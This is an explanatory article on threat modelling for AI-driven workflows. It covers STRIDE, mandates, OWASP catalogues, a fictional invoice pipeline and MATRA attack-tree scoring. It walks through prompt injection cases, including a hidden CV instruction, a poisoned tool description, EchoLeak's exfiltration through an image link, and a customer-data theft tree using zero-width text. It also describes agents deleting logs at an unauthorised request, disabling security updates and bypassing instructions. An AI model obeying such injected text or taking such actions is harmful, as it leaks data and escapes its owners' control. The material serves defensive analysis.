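# Threat modelling for AI-driven workflows: wrong outputs, excessive agency, injected instructions and drift

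## AI-driven workflows and what a threat model does

An AI-driven workflow is an automated process in which a language model or another AI component carries out at least one step. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use these models to sort support tickets, draft replies and query databases. In an invoice-payment workflow, the model reads suppliers' bills before the company pays them. Ordinary software usually handles the other steps, such as fetching a file, updating a database or calling a bank's systems.

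A threat model is a written account of what can go wrong in a system. It lists the assets worth protecting (such as money, customer records or passwords), how each could be harmed, the likelihood and impact of each harm, and the controls the system's owners have chosen. Security engineers wrote threat models long before language models existed, and most of the method also applies to AI-driven workflows. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks, since AI systems run on the same hardware, software and networks as other systems. The step that runs the language model needs more thought because it behaves differently from the code before and after it.

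### How a model step differs from ordinary code

Code that adds up a bill always gives the same total for the same lines, but a language model can produce different text, and occasionally a different decision, from the same input. The model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and in most deployments the software then picks one of the likelier tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers sometimes make use of this variation. *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, describes a "voting" pattern in which a system runs the same task several times to get a range of answers. For risk assessment, though, the variation is mostly a nuisance, because one passed test is some evidence of how often a step succeeds but doesn't guarantee that the next run will.

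A model step also has no separate channel for instructions. Suppose a recruiter's system sends a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV, as one stretch of text. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, the model may do so. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares the attack with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data whatever the data contains. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will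 ever be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

A language model can also produce wrong outputs that look correct, whereas conventional software often fails visibly, with a crash or an empty field. If a model has to report a delivery date from a document that contains none, it may supply one anyway, in the right format. The next step in the workflow can't distinguish that date from a real one unless someone has built a check.

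### Fixed pipelines and agents

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, such as extracting the fields, checking them and filing the record. The model performs its assigned step, and the code moves on to the next. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is any function the model can invoke, such as a web search, a shell command or a payment interface. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the loop as plan, select a tool, execute, update the state, and repeat until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

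Schluntz and Zhang use "workflow" only for fixed pipelines. Here, "AI-driven workflow" covers both fixed pipelines and agents, including an agent inside one step of an otherwise fixed pipeline. They advise starting with the simplest thing that works. Fixed pipelines are predictable, while agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can say beforehand how many steps the job will take, but agents cost more and their errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nothing catches, completes a 20-step task without a mistake about two times in three (0.98 to the power 20 is roughly 0.67). Real agents can do better than that because they see the results of their tool calls and sometimes correct themselves, or worse if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

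A fixed pipeline has few possible paths, so an analyst can examine each one. An agent can take any path its tools and permissions allow, including sequences of actions its builders didn't anticipate, so the analysis has to start from what the agent could do.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security engineer who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, organised the subject around four questions in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. In the original wording, reproduced in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, he asks "What are you building?", then how it could go wrong once built, what to do about each problem, and whether the analysis was decent. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, later adopted the questions with small changes in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* The first became "What are we working on?", which suits a workflow that is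 already running, and the last became whether "we" did "a good enough job".

Each question produces a part of the document. The first produces a map of the system, the second a list of rated threats, and the third a set of controls. The fourth calls for tests and a statement of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The fourth question is also hard to answer. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack, acknowledge in *Threat Modeling*, an article on Microsoft's method, that there is no well-established way to measure how good a threat model is.

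The map is usually a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters a system, where it goes and what handles it on the way. Hernan and colleagues draw processes as circles, data stores as pairs of parallel lines, data flows as arrows, and the people or outside systems at the ends, which they call interactors, as rectangles. A dotted line marks each trust boundary, which is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that merit different degrees of trust. Trust here means trust to do a particular thing, so a part may be trusted with one task and not another.

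Incoming email and web pages that an agent fetches cross a trust boundary. Dehghantanha puts another, less obvious boundary at the model's own output, arguing that a language model is in effect an untrusted code generator and that the system should validate what it produces before executing any of it. On this view, a model step has a trust boundary at both its input and its output, even when the model runs on the company's own servers and every other component is sound.

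Boundaries show where problems can cross, but the damage they do afterwards depends largely on least privilege, the principle of granting each step only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among their classic design principles, and it applies unchanged to model steps. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, OWASP, an open-source community that publishes security guidance, gives the example of an agent that recommends products to customers. The agent may need to read the products table, but it does not need to read any other table or to insert, change or delete records.

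For the question of what can go wrong, many teams work through STRIDE, a list of six threats that goes back to a Microsoft memo, *The Threats To Our Products*:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, as when a fraudster writes to a company under a supplier's name.
- Tampering is changing data without authorisation.
- Repudiation is denying responsibility for an action, honestly or not, which leaves the designer to ask what evidence the system keeps.
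- Information disclosure is giving information to someone who has no right to see it.
- Denial of service is using up the resources a system needs in order to work.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining the ability to do something without the authorisation for it.

Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each STRIDE threat with the property that guards against it: spoofing with authentication, tampering with integrity, repudiation with non-repudiation, information disclosure with confidentiality, denial of service with availability, and elevation of privilege with authorisation. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that the categories overlap, since an attacker who has gained extra privileges can go on to tamper with data. The list still works well enough for helping people think of threats.

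It handles mistakes poorly, though. Suppose a step with permission to edit customer records edits the wrong ones. Nobody has spoofed anything or exceeded their rights, and because the change was formally authorised, it isn't tampering either. Yet the edit violates integrity, which Hernan and colleagues define as data changing only in appropriate ways and by appropriate people. AI-driven workflows need a list of failures that includes both accidents and attacks.

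### Four kinds of failure

Output integrity means that a step's output is correct and complete enough for the next step to rely on. It fails when the output is wrong but plausible. For instance, a step that summarises contracts might report a 90-day notice period as 60 days, and the next step would then put the wrong date in the calendar.

Excessive agency means a step has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires, so that an error or an attack can do harm. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises incoming mail, built with an off-the-shelf extension that can also send messages. A malicious email leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. With a read-only extension, the model could not have forwarded anything.

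That email is also a case of prompt injection, in which a model treats text as an instruction even though its author had no authority to give one. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model had to process anyway, like the hidden line in the CV. If the injection replaces the step's goal with the attacker's, the result is goal hijacking. For example, the CV scorer might still produce a score, but one that favours the candidate who hid the line.

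A pipeline drifts when its outputs, aims or permissions gradually depart from what its owners specified, without one clear point of failure. Goal drift is the usual term for an agent's behaviour moving away from the objective it was given. Permissions and trust can drift as well. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can alter contracts and approve payments, while the audit logs look legitimate.

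| Failure | Does it need an attacker? | One step or many? | Where does the harm lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible output | No | One is enough, though later steps can spread the error | In the output |
| Excessive agency | No, an error or an attack can set it off | One is enough | In the action |
| Injected instructions | Normally yes | One lets the text in, others may carry it further | In either |
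| Drift | No, though an attacker can exploit it | Many steps or many runs | In either |

The word "normally" is there because an innocent author can also cause an injection. A human reader would see nothing unusual in a memo that ends with a request to forward it to all staff, but an agent with a mail tool might act on the request. The rows also describe different kinds of things. An injection is a cause, while excessive agency is a weakness that may exist in a system for years without doing harm until a wrong output or an injection triggers it. One incident can involve two or three rows, and it's better to record it under each than to argue about where it belongs.

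Three of the four threats have a rough counterpart in the best-known public list, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' views against thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, excessive agency third (up from sixth in 2025) and misinformation, the closest match to wrong but plausible output, seventh. Drift has no entry of its own. This may reflect the limits of incident records more than how common drift is, since a failure with no clear starting point is hard to report as an incident. A team that takes its threats only from the list is likely to miss drift.

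### Why accidents belong beside attacks

Threat modelling developed to deal with attackers, and there was a decent reason to leave mistakes to the testing department. Hernan and colleagues argue that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in ordinary use might not be worth anyone's time, but an attacker can make it serious by setting up the exact conditions that trigger it.

The reasoning is weaker for a language model, whose mistakes are far more common, and weaker still when the model can write to a database. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a threat modelling method that rates accidents as rigorously as attacks, gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the booking be unpaid. Paid and confirmed bookings disappear too, customers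 get cancellation notices, and the payment software starts trying to issue refunds, which is about as much damage as a saboteur with the same database access could do. An agent can also do damage by pursuing its goal too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

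OWASP's definition of excessive agency applies whatever made the model malfunction. Many of the controls also work regardless of the cause. A read-only database account will block the cancellation whether the model issued it by mistake or because a hostile email prompted it. An organisation that analyses accidents and attacks separately may pay for that control twice, or not have it at all if each team assumes the other is responsible for it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto also warns against "exaggerating attention on adversaries".

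Accidental errors and attacks require different tests. A team can estimate how often a step makes accidental errors by running it on a few hundred typical inputs, and the estimate will hold as long as the inputs and the model stay roughly the same. But an attacker keeps trying atypical inputs until one works, so a low failure rate on ordinary traffic is little evidence of how the step will perform under attack.

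## Mapping the workflow and stating its mandate

The first of Shostack's four questions asks what the team is working on, and a data flow diagram gives only part of the answer. It shows where data goes, but usually not whose password a step uses or whether anyone can reverse what the step does. An analyst can add these details with an inventory that records, for every step:

- what it reads, and who can write to each of those sources
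- whose credentials it uses
- what it can change or send
- what it stores for later runs
- whether anyone can undo its effects, and until when

Who can write to a source matters because a language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction. A shared mailbox, for example, accepts messages from anyone who knows the address. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook, but an agent reads them to decide which tool to call, so they belong in the inventory too. In *Every Component Passed Review*, security architect Christian Schneider shows a malicious description for a tool that checks a project's software packages. The description includes an instruction, presented as an audit requirement, for the agent to first read the project's password and key files and pass their contents to the tool.

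The analyst should name the actual account under credentials, since several steps often share one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys. They also warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

Under "change or send", the analyst should list everything the account permits, including actions the step has never taken. Stored data needs similar care because it can carry a problem from one run to the next. In one of Schneider's examples, a summary written by one user on Tuesday becomes part of the model's input for another user on Friday. A plain yes or no is rarely enough to describe whether an action can be undone, since a firm may be able to cancel a payment this afternoon but not tomorrow.

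### The invoice workflow

This example uses a fictional firm and invented figures. The firm receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month by email. A language model extracts the fields from each invoice, such as the supplier, the amount and the purchase order number. An agent then matches the invoice to a purchase order, the firm's record of what it ordered and at what price. This step uses an agent because suppliers often leave out the order number, and the model then has to search for the right order.

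If the invoice and the order disagree, a model emails the supplier about the mismatch. If they agree, ordinary code schedules the payment. Every night, another model uses the day's emails and match results to update the firm's notes on each supplier. The matching and email steps read these notes on later runs.

| Step | Reads (and who can write there) | Credentials | Can change or send | Stores for later runs | Can anyone undo it? |
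|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (model) | Invoice emails (anyone who knows the address) | Intake account | Adds invoice records | Invoice records | Yes, until payment |
| Matching (agent) | Invoice records (extraction step), purchase orders (purchasing staff), supplier notes (notes job) | Finance account | Marks invoices as matched or mismatched, but can also schedule payments and edit supplier records | Match results | Yes, until payment |
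| Email (model) | Mismatches (matching step), suppliers' replies (anyone who knows the address), supplier notes (notes job) | Mailbox account | Sends email to any address | Sent mail | No |
| Payment (code) | Matched invoices (matching step), bank details on file (finance staff and anything using the finance account) | Finance account | Schedules payments, but can also edit supplier records | Payment history | Until the bank processes the payment the next morning |
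| Notes (model, nightly) | The day's emails (anyone who knows the address), match results (matching step) | Notes account | Rewrites supplier notes | Supplier notes | Only if the firm keeps old versions |

The matching agent shares an account with the payment code, so it can schedule payments and change a supplier's bank details, although its job requires neither. Someone probably set this up to save a few hours' work, and an ordinary diagram would not show the shared account.

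The supplier notes are a less obvious problem because they look like an internal file and only an internal job can write to them. That job takes its material from emails that anyone can send, so an analyst who labels the notes "internal, trusted" has overlooked where the text came from.

### The mandate

A mandate is the written statement of what a step may read, change, send and spend, and on whose behalf. The inventory records what each step can do, while the mandate sets out what the firm wants it to do. Here is the firm's mandate for the whole workflow:

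- **Read:** the invoice mailbox, purchase orders, supplier records and supplier notes.
- **Change:** invoice records, match results and supplier notes. No step may change bank details.
- **Send:** emails about mismatches, only to addresses on file.
- **Spend:** up to 5,000 euros for each matched invoice, paid only to the bank account on file.
- **On whose behalf:** the accounts team. Everything else, including larger invoices and disputes that the emails don't settle, goes to a member of that team.

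The rule on bank details is a prohibition, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend writing such "do-not-do" rules explicitly. They also advise that the people who design or operate a system, rather than the agent, should decide when the system needs human approval.

The line stating whom the workflow acts for is easy to leave out. In a scenario from the same guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. A mandate naming who could request work on the logs would have given the builders something to check the request against.

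Comparing the mandate with the inventory reveals excessive agency even without considering an attacker. In the example, two accounts can do more than the mandate allows. The finance account can edit bank details, which no step is allowed to do, and the mailbox account can write to any address. Copying the mandate into the model's instructions wouldn't close either gap, since the agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

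The mandate also needs checking, and a good way to do that is to look for harmful actions its wording would allow. The limit of 5,000 euros applies to each invoice, so 10,000 invoices a month could total 50 million euros without breaking it. The mandate would also allow an email that reveals one supplier's prices to another, if the second supplier's address is on file. Nobody has defined "matched", so for now it means whatever the matching agent accepts.

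It is also unclear whether this firm should automate payments at all. The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers does not fit that description. Although ordinary code makes the payments, it pays whatever the agent has marked as matched, so the agent in effect decides who gets paid.

### Following whole paths

An analyst could examine each step of this workflow on its own and still miss a way to lose money. Suppose a supplier writes to the invoice mailbox, falsely claiming that the purchasing team has agreed to a 15 per cent fuel surcharge on its future bills. That night the notes job records the surcharge as a fact about the supplier. A month later an invoice for 4,600 euros arrives against an order for 4,000. The matching agent reads the note, attributes the difference to the surcharge, and marks the invoice as matched.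 The payment code then pays 4,600 euros to the account on file.

Every step has worked as intended, and the payment is within the limit. The fault appears only when someone follows the supplier's claim from the mailbox to the notes and then to the decision to pay. The firm could make the same overpayment by accident if the purchasing team agreed to a surcharge on one delivery and the notes job recorded it as permanent.

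Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, recommends listing every point where an attacker could introduce content, then writing a concrete scenario for each and following it through the system. At every stage the analyst asks what could go wrong, what would prevent it and what happens if that control fails. It also helps to work backwards from irreversible actions, such as a sent email or a completed payment, and ask which text could have influenced them. A path may run through storage and take weeks, as the surcharge does, so the analyst has to follow it across runs as well as steps.

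Paths can also connect a system's most exposed part to its most powerful one. In another of Schneider's scenarios, a customer hides an instruction in a support ticket. The agent that sorts tickets passes the instruction on with the rest of the message to a second agent, which has authority to modify accounts and carries it out. A supervising agent logs the exchange as legitimate because all the agents followed the protocol for talking to each other.

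### EchoLeak and the dispute over STRIDE

Researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated an attack that follows such a path in a real product, Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The vulnerability, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, became public in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Schneider's slides describe the flow of data, which runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions in invisible text. The victim doesn't need to open it.
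2. Days later, the victim asks Copilot to summarise recent emails.
3. Copilot's retrieval system, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, picks up the attacker's email.
4. The model follows the hidden instructions and adds an image link to its reply. The link's web address contains text from the most sensitive recent email.
5. The victim's browser tries to load the image and, by requesting that address, sends the text out of the company.

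Microsoft has since fixed the problem on its own servers. Schneider uses the case to argue that a reviewer using STRIDE can approve every component of a system and still miss the attack. In his account, no component is obviously broken, but together they leak the victim's mail. The reviewer finds that email intake is authenticated, the retrieval system filters content, only authorised users can reach the model, and the tools have permission checks and a list of approved uses.

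Schneider's example is persuasive but limited as evidence. It describes what a typical review "might conclude", not a review that anyone at Microsoft carried out. His four components also leave out the browser, where the data escaped. A diagram that followed the rules of Hernan and colleagues would show an arrow from the browser to an outside server, crossing a trust boundary, and the STRIDE question about information disclosure applies directly to that arrow.

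What happened at the model also fits a STRIDE category, elevation of privilege. An outsider who could only send email gained control over a process that could read the victim's mailbox. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), Copilot leaked the data using the victim's own permissions.

Adding the browser to the review might not have been enough. Schneider's slides describe an "EchoLeak style" exit as an encoded web address on an approved content network. A reviewer who saw that the browser loaded images only from approved addresses could reasonably have passed it too. To see the danger, the reviewer would need to know that the model writes the image address, that it has just read private mail, and that the same input contains a stranger's text.

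Schneider's claim holds for a reviewer who checks components one at a time, but it isn't a good reason to give up STRIDE. He presents his method as an addition to traditional threat modelling, and writes that applying STRIDE to the whole attack path would expose the problem.

STRIDE also helps analysts find ordinary weaknesses that they might overlook while tracing a clever attack. In the invoice workflow, the analyst considers spoofing by asking how the mailbox verifies a sender. For repudiation, the analyst examines the shared finance account, because the firm's logs can't show whether the agent or the payment code edited a record. For denial of service, the analyst considers whether somebody could send 50,000 fake invoices in a night. These checks take little effort, and fixing one weak component can close several attack paths.

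The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners criticise traditional component-level analysis more strongly than Schneider does, calling it "insufficient" for agentic systems. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec. In STPA, which comes from safety engineering, analysts examine a system's control actions and work out when each would be dangerous. For example, scheduling a payment does harm if the workflow does it for the wrong invoice, twice or too late. These failures can happen without an attacker, so STPA covers some of the accidents that STRIDE handles poorly. STPA takes more work than STRIDE, and a small team could reasonably begin by applying STRIDE to the components and then trace the paths that end in a payment or an email.

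### What the threat catalogues cover

Once the map exists, published catalogues can help the analyst think of threats to it. Schneider calls OWASP's list of agent risks "a checklist with no map" when it is used without his five zones of the system.

According to SC Media, the 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications has seven entries besides prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation. Three of them are sensitive information disclosure, improper output handling and supply chain risks from other people's models, data and tools. A fourth, data and model poisoning, corrupts the material a model learns from. Unbounded consumption is uncontrolled use of the model that runs up costs or disrupts the service. Hidden context exposure is the leak of material given to the model but not shown to the user, such as the developer's instructions. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect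 the numerical form in which many systems store documents for retrieval.

In December 2025, OWASP published a list for agents, separate from its LLM list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The invoice workflow needs both lists because the extraction model only fills in fields, while the matching agent chooses its own actions. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names the agentic entries and gives EchoLeak as its example of the first, agent goal hijack.

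The table groups the entries from both lists and the agencies' guidance by the four kinds of failure. The grouping is approximate because some entries describe a cause and others a consequence.

| Failure | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 (2025) | Agencies' guidance (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible output | Misinformation; improper output handling, where the next step accepts an output without validation | Cascading failures; human-agent trust exploitation | Accuracy, under accountability risks; errors that spread, under structural risks |
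| Excessive agency | Excessive agency | Tool misuse and exploitation; identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution | Privilege risks; design and configuration risks |
| Injected instructions | Prompt injection; vector and embedding weaknesses, where they let harmful text in | Agent goal hijack; memory and context poisoning; insecure inter-agent communication | Malicious exploitation, under behaviour risks; instructions from tools, under structural risks |
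| Drift | No entry | Rogue agents, in part | Advice on monitoring |

Supply chain risks appear on both OWASP lists and could lead to any of the four failures, since a compromised tool or model can misbehave in many ways. Sensitive information disclosure usually results from one of these failures, as it did in EchoLeak.

MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, including prompt injection. It helps most with the third row of the table. It does not cover errors that the extraction model makes without an attacker's involvement.

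MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, has seven layers, which Schneider lists as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The layers are places to look for failures, so they don't match the rows of the table. Schneider uses MAESTRO at the end of an analysis to check whether he has missed a layer. In the invoice workflow, checking the evaluation and observability layer might lead someone to ask who reads the logs.

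The catalogues cover accidental errors only briefly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's 2026 definition of misinformation includes errors credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action. That would include an extraction model reading a 1,250-euro invoice as 12,500 euros. But this is a single entry for many kinds of mistake, including misread dates, missing lines, duplicate invoices and correct amounts recorded against the wrong supplier.

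The agentic list focuses even more on attackers, and several entries in Sotiropoulos's overview begin with attackers or adversaries. The clearest exception is cascading failures, which can start with "a single fault". In his example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, perhaps because of a hallucination, and other agents trust the alert and shut down working systems. Even his example of people trusting an agent too much depends on an attacker. Someone poisons an assistant's memory, the assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. An accidental error in the same message could mislead the operator just as easily.

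The agencies discuss accidents at greater length. They describe agents that misinterpret ambiguous requests, models that produce plausible answers without the necessary knowledge, and hallucinated outputs that other agents accept as true.

Drift gets the least attention. Sotiropoulos lists behavioural drift, repeated injections and compromised components as causes of rogue agents, but his example, an agent that deleted a company's production database, is a sudden failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline and to audit changes in its privileges. This advice is part of their monitoring recommendations, but drift is not one of their five groups of risk.

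An analyst can fill both gaps by asking two more questions of every step in the inventory: what happens if its output is wrong but looks right, and what might have changed after a thousand runs? With these added, the map of the invoice workflow yields a first list of threats:

- The extraction model misreads an amount, and the matching agent finds an order that seems to fit it.
- The matching agent, trying to resolve a discrepancy, edits a supplier's bank details through the shared finance account.
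- Hidden text in an invoice leads the email step to send confidential prices to an outside address.
- The supplier notes fill up with exceptions until the matching agent accepts invoices that it would have rejected a year earlier.

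## Rating the risks with attack trees

The invoice firm now has a list of four threats and probably can't deal with them all at once. To decide which matter most, it could use MATRA, a method that Van hamme and colleagues based on NIST SP 800-30, a US government guide to risk assessment. They demonstrate it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with a single agent that can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and store memories for later sessions.

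In the example, a developer runs an online booking platform alone and instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram. An email plug-in lets the agent read and answer customers' support requests. The agent can also query the platform's live database, which holds customer details, bookings and invoices. OpenClaw's sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, is off by default.

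### Assets, impacts and threat sources

MATRA starts from the harm and works backwards to its possible causes, so that analysts don't waste time on weaknesses that couldn't hurt the business much. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets in it. For OpenClaw, Van hamme and colleagues list seven: the keys for outside services, the messaging accounts, the developer's files, the agent's memory, the agent software itself, the database and the platform's customers. The customers are on the list because an attacker who controls the agent could send them fraudulent messages in the developer's name.

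The analyst then chooses the threat sources, which are the people, groups or conditions that could cause the harm, including only those with a credible motive and a realistic way in. The booking platform has four threat sources. A malicious customer has low technical capability, a competitor has moderate capability, and an opportunistic outsider is between the two. The fourth is accident, which the method includes whenever an agent can use tools on its own.

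For each asset, the system's owner estimates what it would cost the business if a threat source compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. There are three grades:

- Low means limited disruption or loss, with a quick recovery.
- Moderate means noticeable disruption or loss, and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources.
- High means major disruption or loss, with a recovery that is slow or perhaps impossible.

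The analyst uses these answers to write impact scenarios, each naming an asset and a specific harm to it. Eight of OpenClaw's nine scenarios have High impact, including stolen keys, leaked customer records and a booking platform that stops working. The ninth, in which an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory, has Moderate impact.

### Building the tree

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks one harmful outcome into the objectives, techniques and concrete routes that could bring it about. The analyst draws one for each scenario, using the data flow diagram to find the routes and catalogues such as OWASP's to find the techniques. Here is a shortened tree for the scenario that Van hamme and colleagues examine most closely, in which a malicious customer steals other customers' data:

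- Outcome: the customer obtains other people's personal details and booking records.
  - Objective: take control of the agent's behaviour.
    - Technique: indirect prompt injection.
      - Route: hidden instructions in an attachment to a support email.
  - Objective: get the data out.
    - Technique: have the agent send the data with a tool.
      - Route: run curl, a program that transfers data over a network.
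      - Route: send an email.
    - Technique: have the agent put the data into a web address in its Telegram reply.
      - Route: an image, which Telegram loads automatically.
      - Route: a link, which the developer has to click.

The attacker needs both objectives, but any one route is enough to achieve an objective.

Each route gets two likelihood ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires. It is High if the attacker has enough skill, Moderate if the attacker falls one grade short, and Low if the gap is two grades. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the route works despite the controls already in place, so a route with no controls gets High. The analyst combines the two ratings with a lookup table:

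| Capability fit | Residual success Low | Residual success Moderate | Residual success High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Skill is irrelevant to accidents, so the analyst estimates how likely the mistake is to happen by itself. The route can't be rated as more likely than that. If a harmful hallucination has a Moderate likelihood, the route stays at Moderate even when nothing blocks it.

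The analyst then works up the tree. Each objective takes the highest likelihood among its routes, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. The outcome requires all the objectives, so its likelihood is the lowest among them. The analyst multiplies that likelihood by the impact, with Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3. A score of 1 is Very Low risk, 2 is Low, 3 or 4 is Moderate, 6 is High and 9 is Very High.

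### The customer-data scenario

The attack begins with an ordinary support request. The customer attaches a file containing instructions that a human reader can't see, for instance because they are written in zero-width characters. When the agent processes the email, the instructions cause it to look up customer records in the database and send them out in a single turn. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact High because leaking personal data has regulatory consequences. With the default settings, both objectives are also High, and the risk is 9.

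Turning on the sandbox and cutting off its network access stops curl, but the risk is still 9. OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the data to the attacker. It can also put the data into the address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the app sends the data out when it loads the image, much as the browser did in EchoLeak. The objective of getting the data out stays High because at least one easy route remains.

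To lower the score, the developer has to close the remaining routes. An allow-list restricts the addresses the agent can email, and a filter checks replies and removes or rewrites any web address that contains encoded data. With both in place, every route out of the system drops to Low, and the risk falls to 3.

| Configuration | Control of the agent | Getting the data out | Overall likelihood | Impact | Risk |
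|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Recipients restricted and links sanitised as well | High | Low | Low | High | 3 |

The injection objective stays High throughout because none of these controls changes what the agent reads. The agent's job is to process customers' emails, so the developer can't block them without giving up the feature. A filter might catch some injected instructions but not all, so Van hamme and colleagues recommend controlling what a manipulated agent can do. Because the scoring rule requires both objectives to succeed, the developer can reduce the risk by making only one of them unlikely.

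Controls on likelihood can't bring the score below 3, because Low likelihood times High impact is 3. To lower it further, the developer would have to reduce the impact, perhaps by giving the agent access to fewer records.

The final score of 3 also depends on a judgement about skill. The malicious customer has low capability, so any route that requires little skill has a High capability fit. In the lookup table, High fit and Low residual success combine to Moderate, which would raise the risk from 3 (Moderate) to 6 (High). The published score therefore holds only if every route out requires at least moderate skill. That is debatable, since the paper describes the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions.

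### Scoring the invoice threats

Here are plausible MATRA ratings for the four invoice threats:

| Threat | Source | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misread amount happens to fit an order | Accident | High | Low | 3 |
| The matching agent edits a supplier's bank details | Accident | Moderate | High | 6 |
| The email step sends confidential prices to an outsider | Malicious supplier | High | Moderate | 6 |
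| Supplier notes fill up with exceptions | Accident | Moderate | Moderate | 4 |

The edit to the bank details shows how the rules apply to an accident. The likelihood that the agent attempts the edit is Moderate, and the likelihood that the edit takes effect is High because the shared finance account permits it. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate, and multiplying it by the High impact gives a score of 6. A fraudster's attempt to provoke the same edit would need a separate row, possibly with a score of 9.

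Ranking threats by these scores can put the less costly one first. The mistaken change of bank details scores twice as high as the misread amounts, so the firm would deal with it first. Suppose misreadings lead the firm to overpay 20 invoices a month by an average of 150 euros, which it never gets back. That costs 36,000 euros a year. If a mistaken change of bank details happens once every four years and costs 40,000 euros each time, it costs an average of 10,000 euros a year, less than a third as much.

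Low, Moderate and High are ranks that don't show how far apart the risks are, so treating them as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that High is three times Low. In the example, the more damaging event costs about 270 times as much as a single overpayment, and the overpayments happen almost a thousand times as often. Louis Anthony Cox described this weakness in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk, and this is most likely when frequent harms tend to be small and severe harms rare, as in many workflows.

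The firm might still reasonably fix the bank details first. Losing 40,000 euros at once could be harder to survive than losing 3,000 a month, and separating two accounts may take only an afternoon. But it should know the amounts when it chooses. Van hamme and colleagues say that analysts using MATRA can replace the three grades with fully quantitative ratings.

### Other weaknesses in the method

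Even without the multiplication, the grades depend on expert judgement, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore keep the scales coarse and record a rating at every point in the tree, so that a colleague who disagrees with the result can find which rating led to it. This is an advantage over a single score chosen in a meeting. However, the likelihood grades have no frequencies attached, so one analyst may use "Moderate" for something that happens every month and another for something that happens every ten years. A team can solve this by writing its own definitions before it starts.

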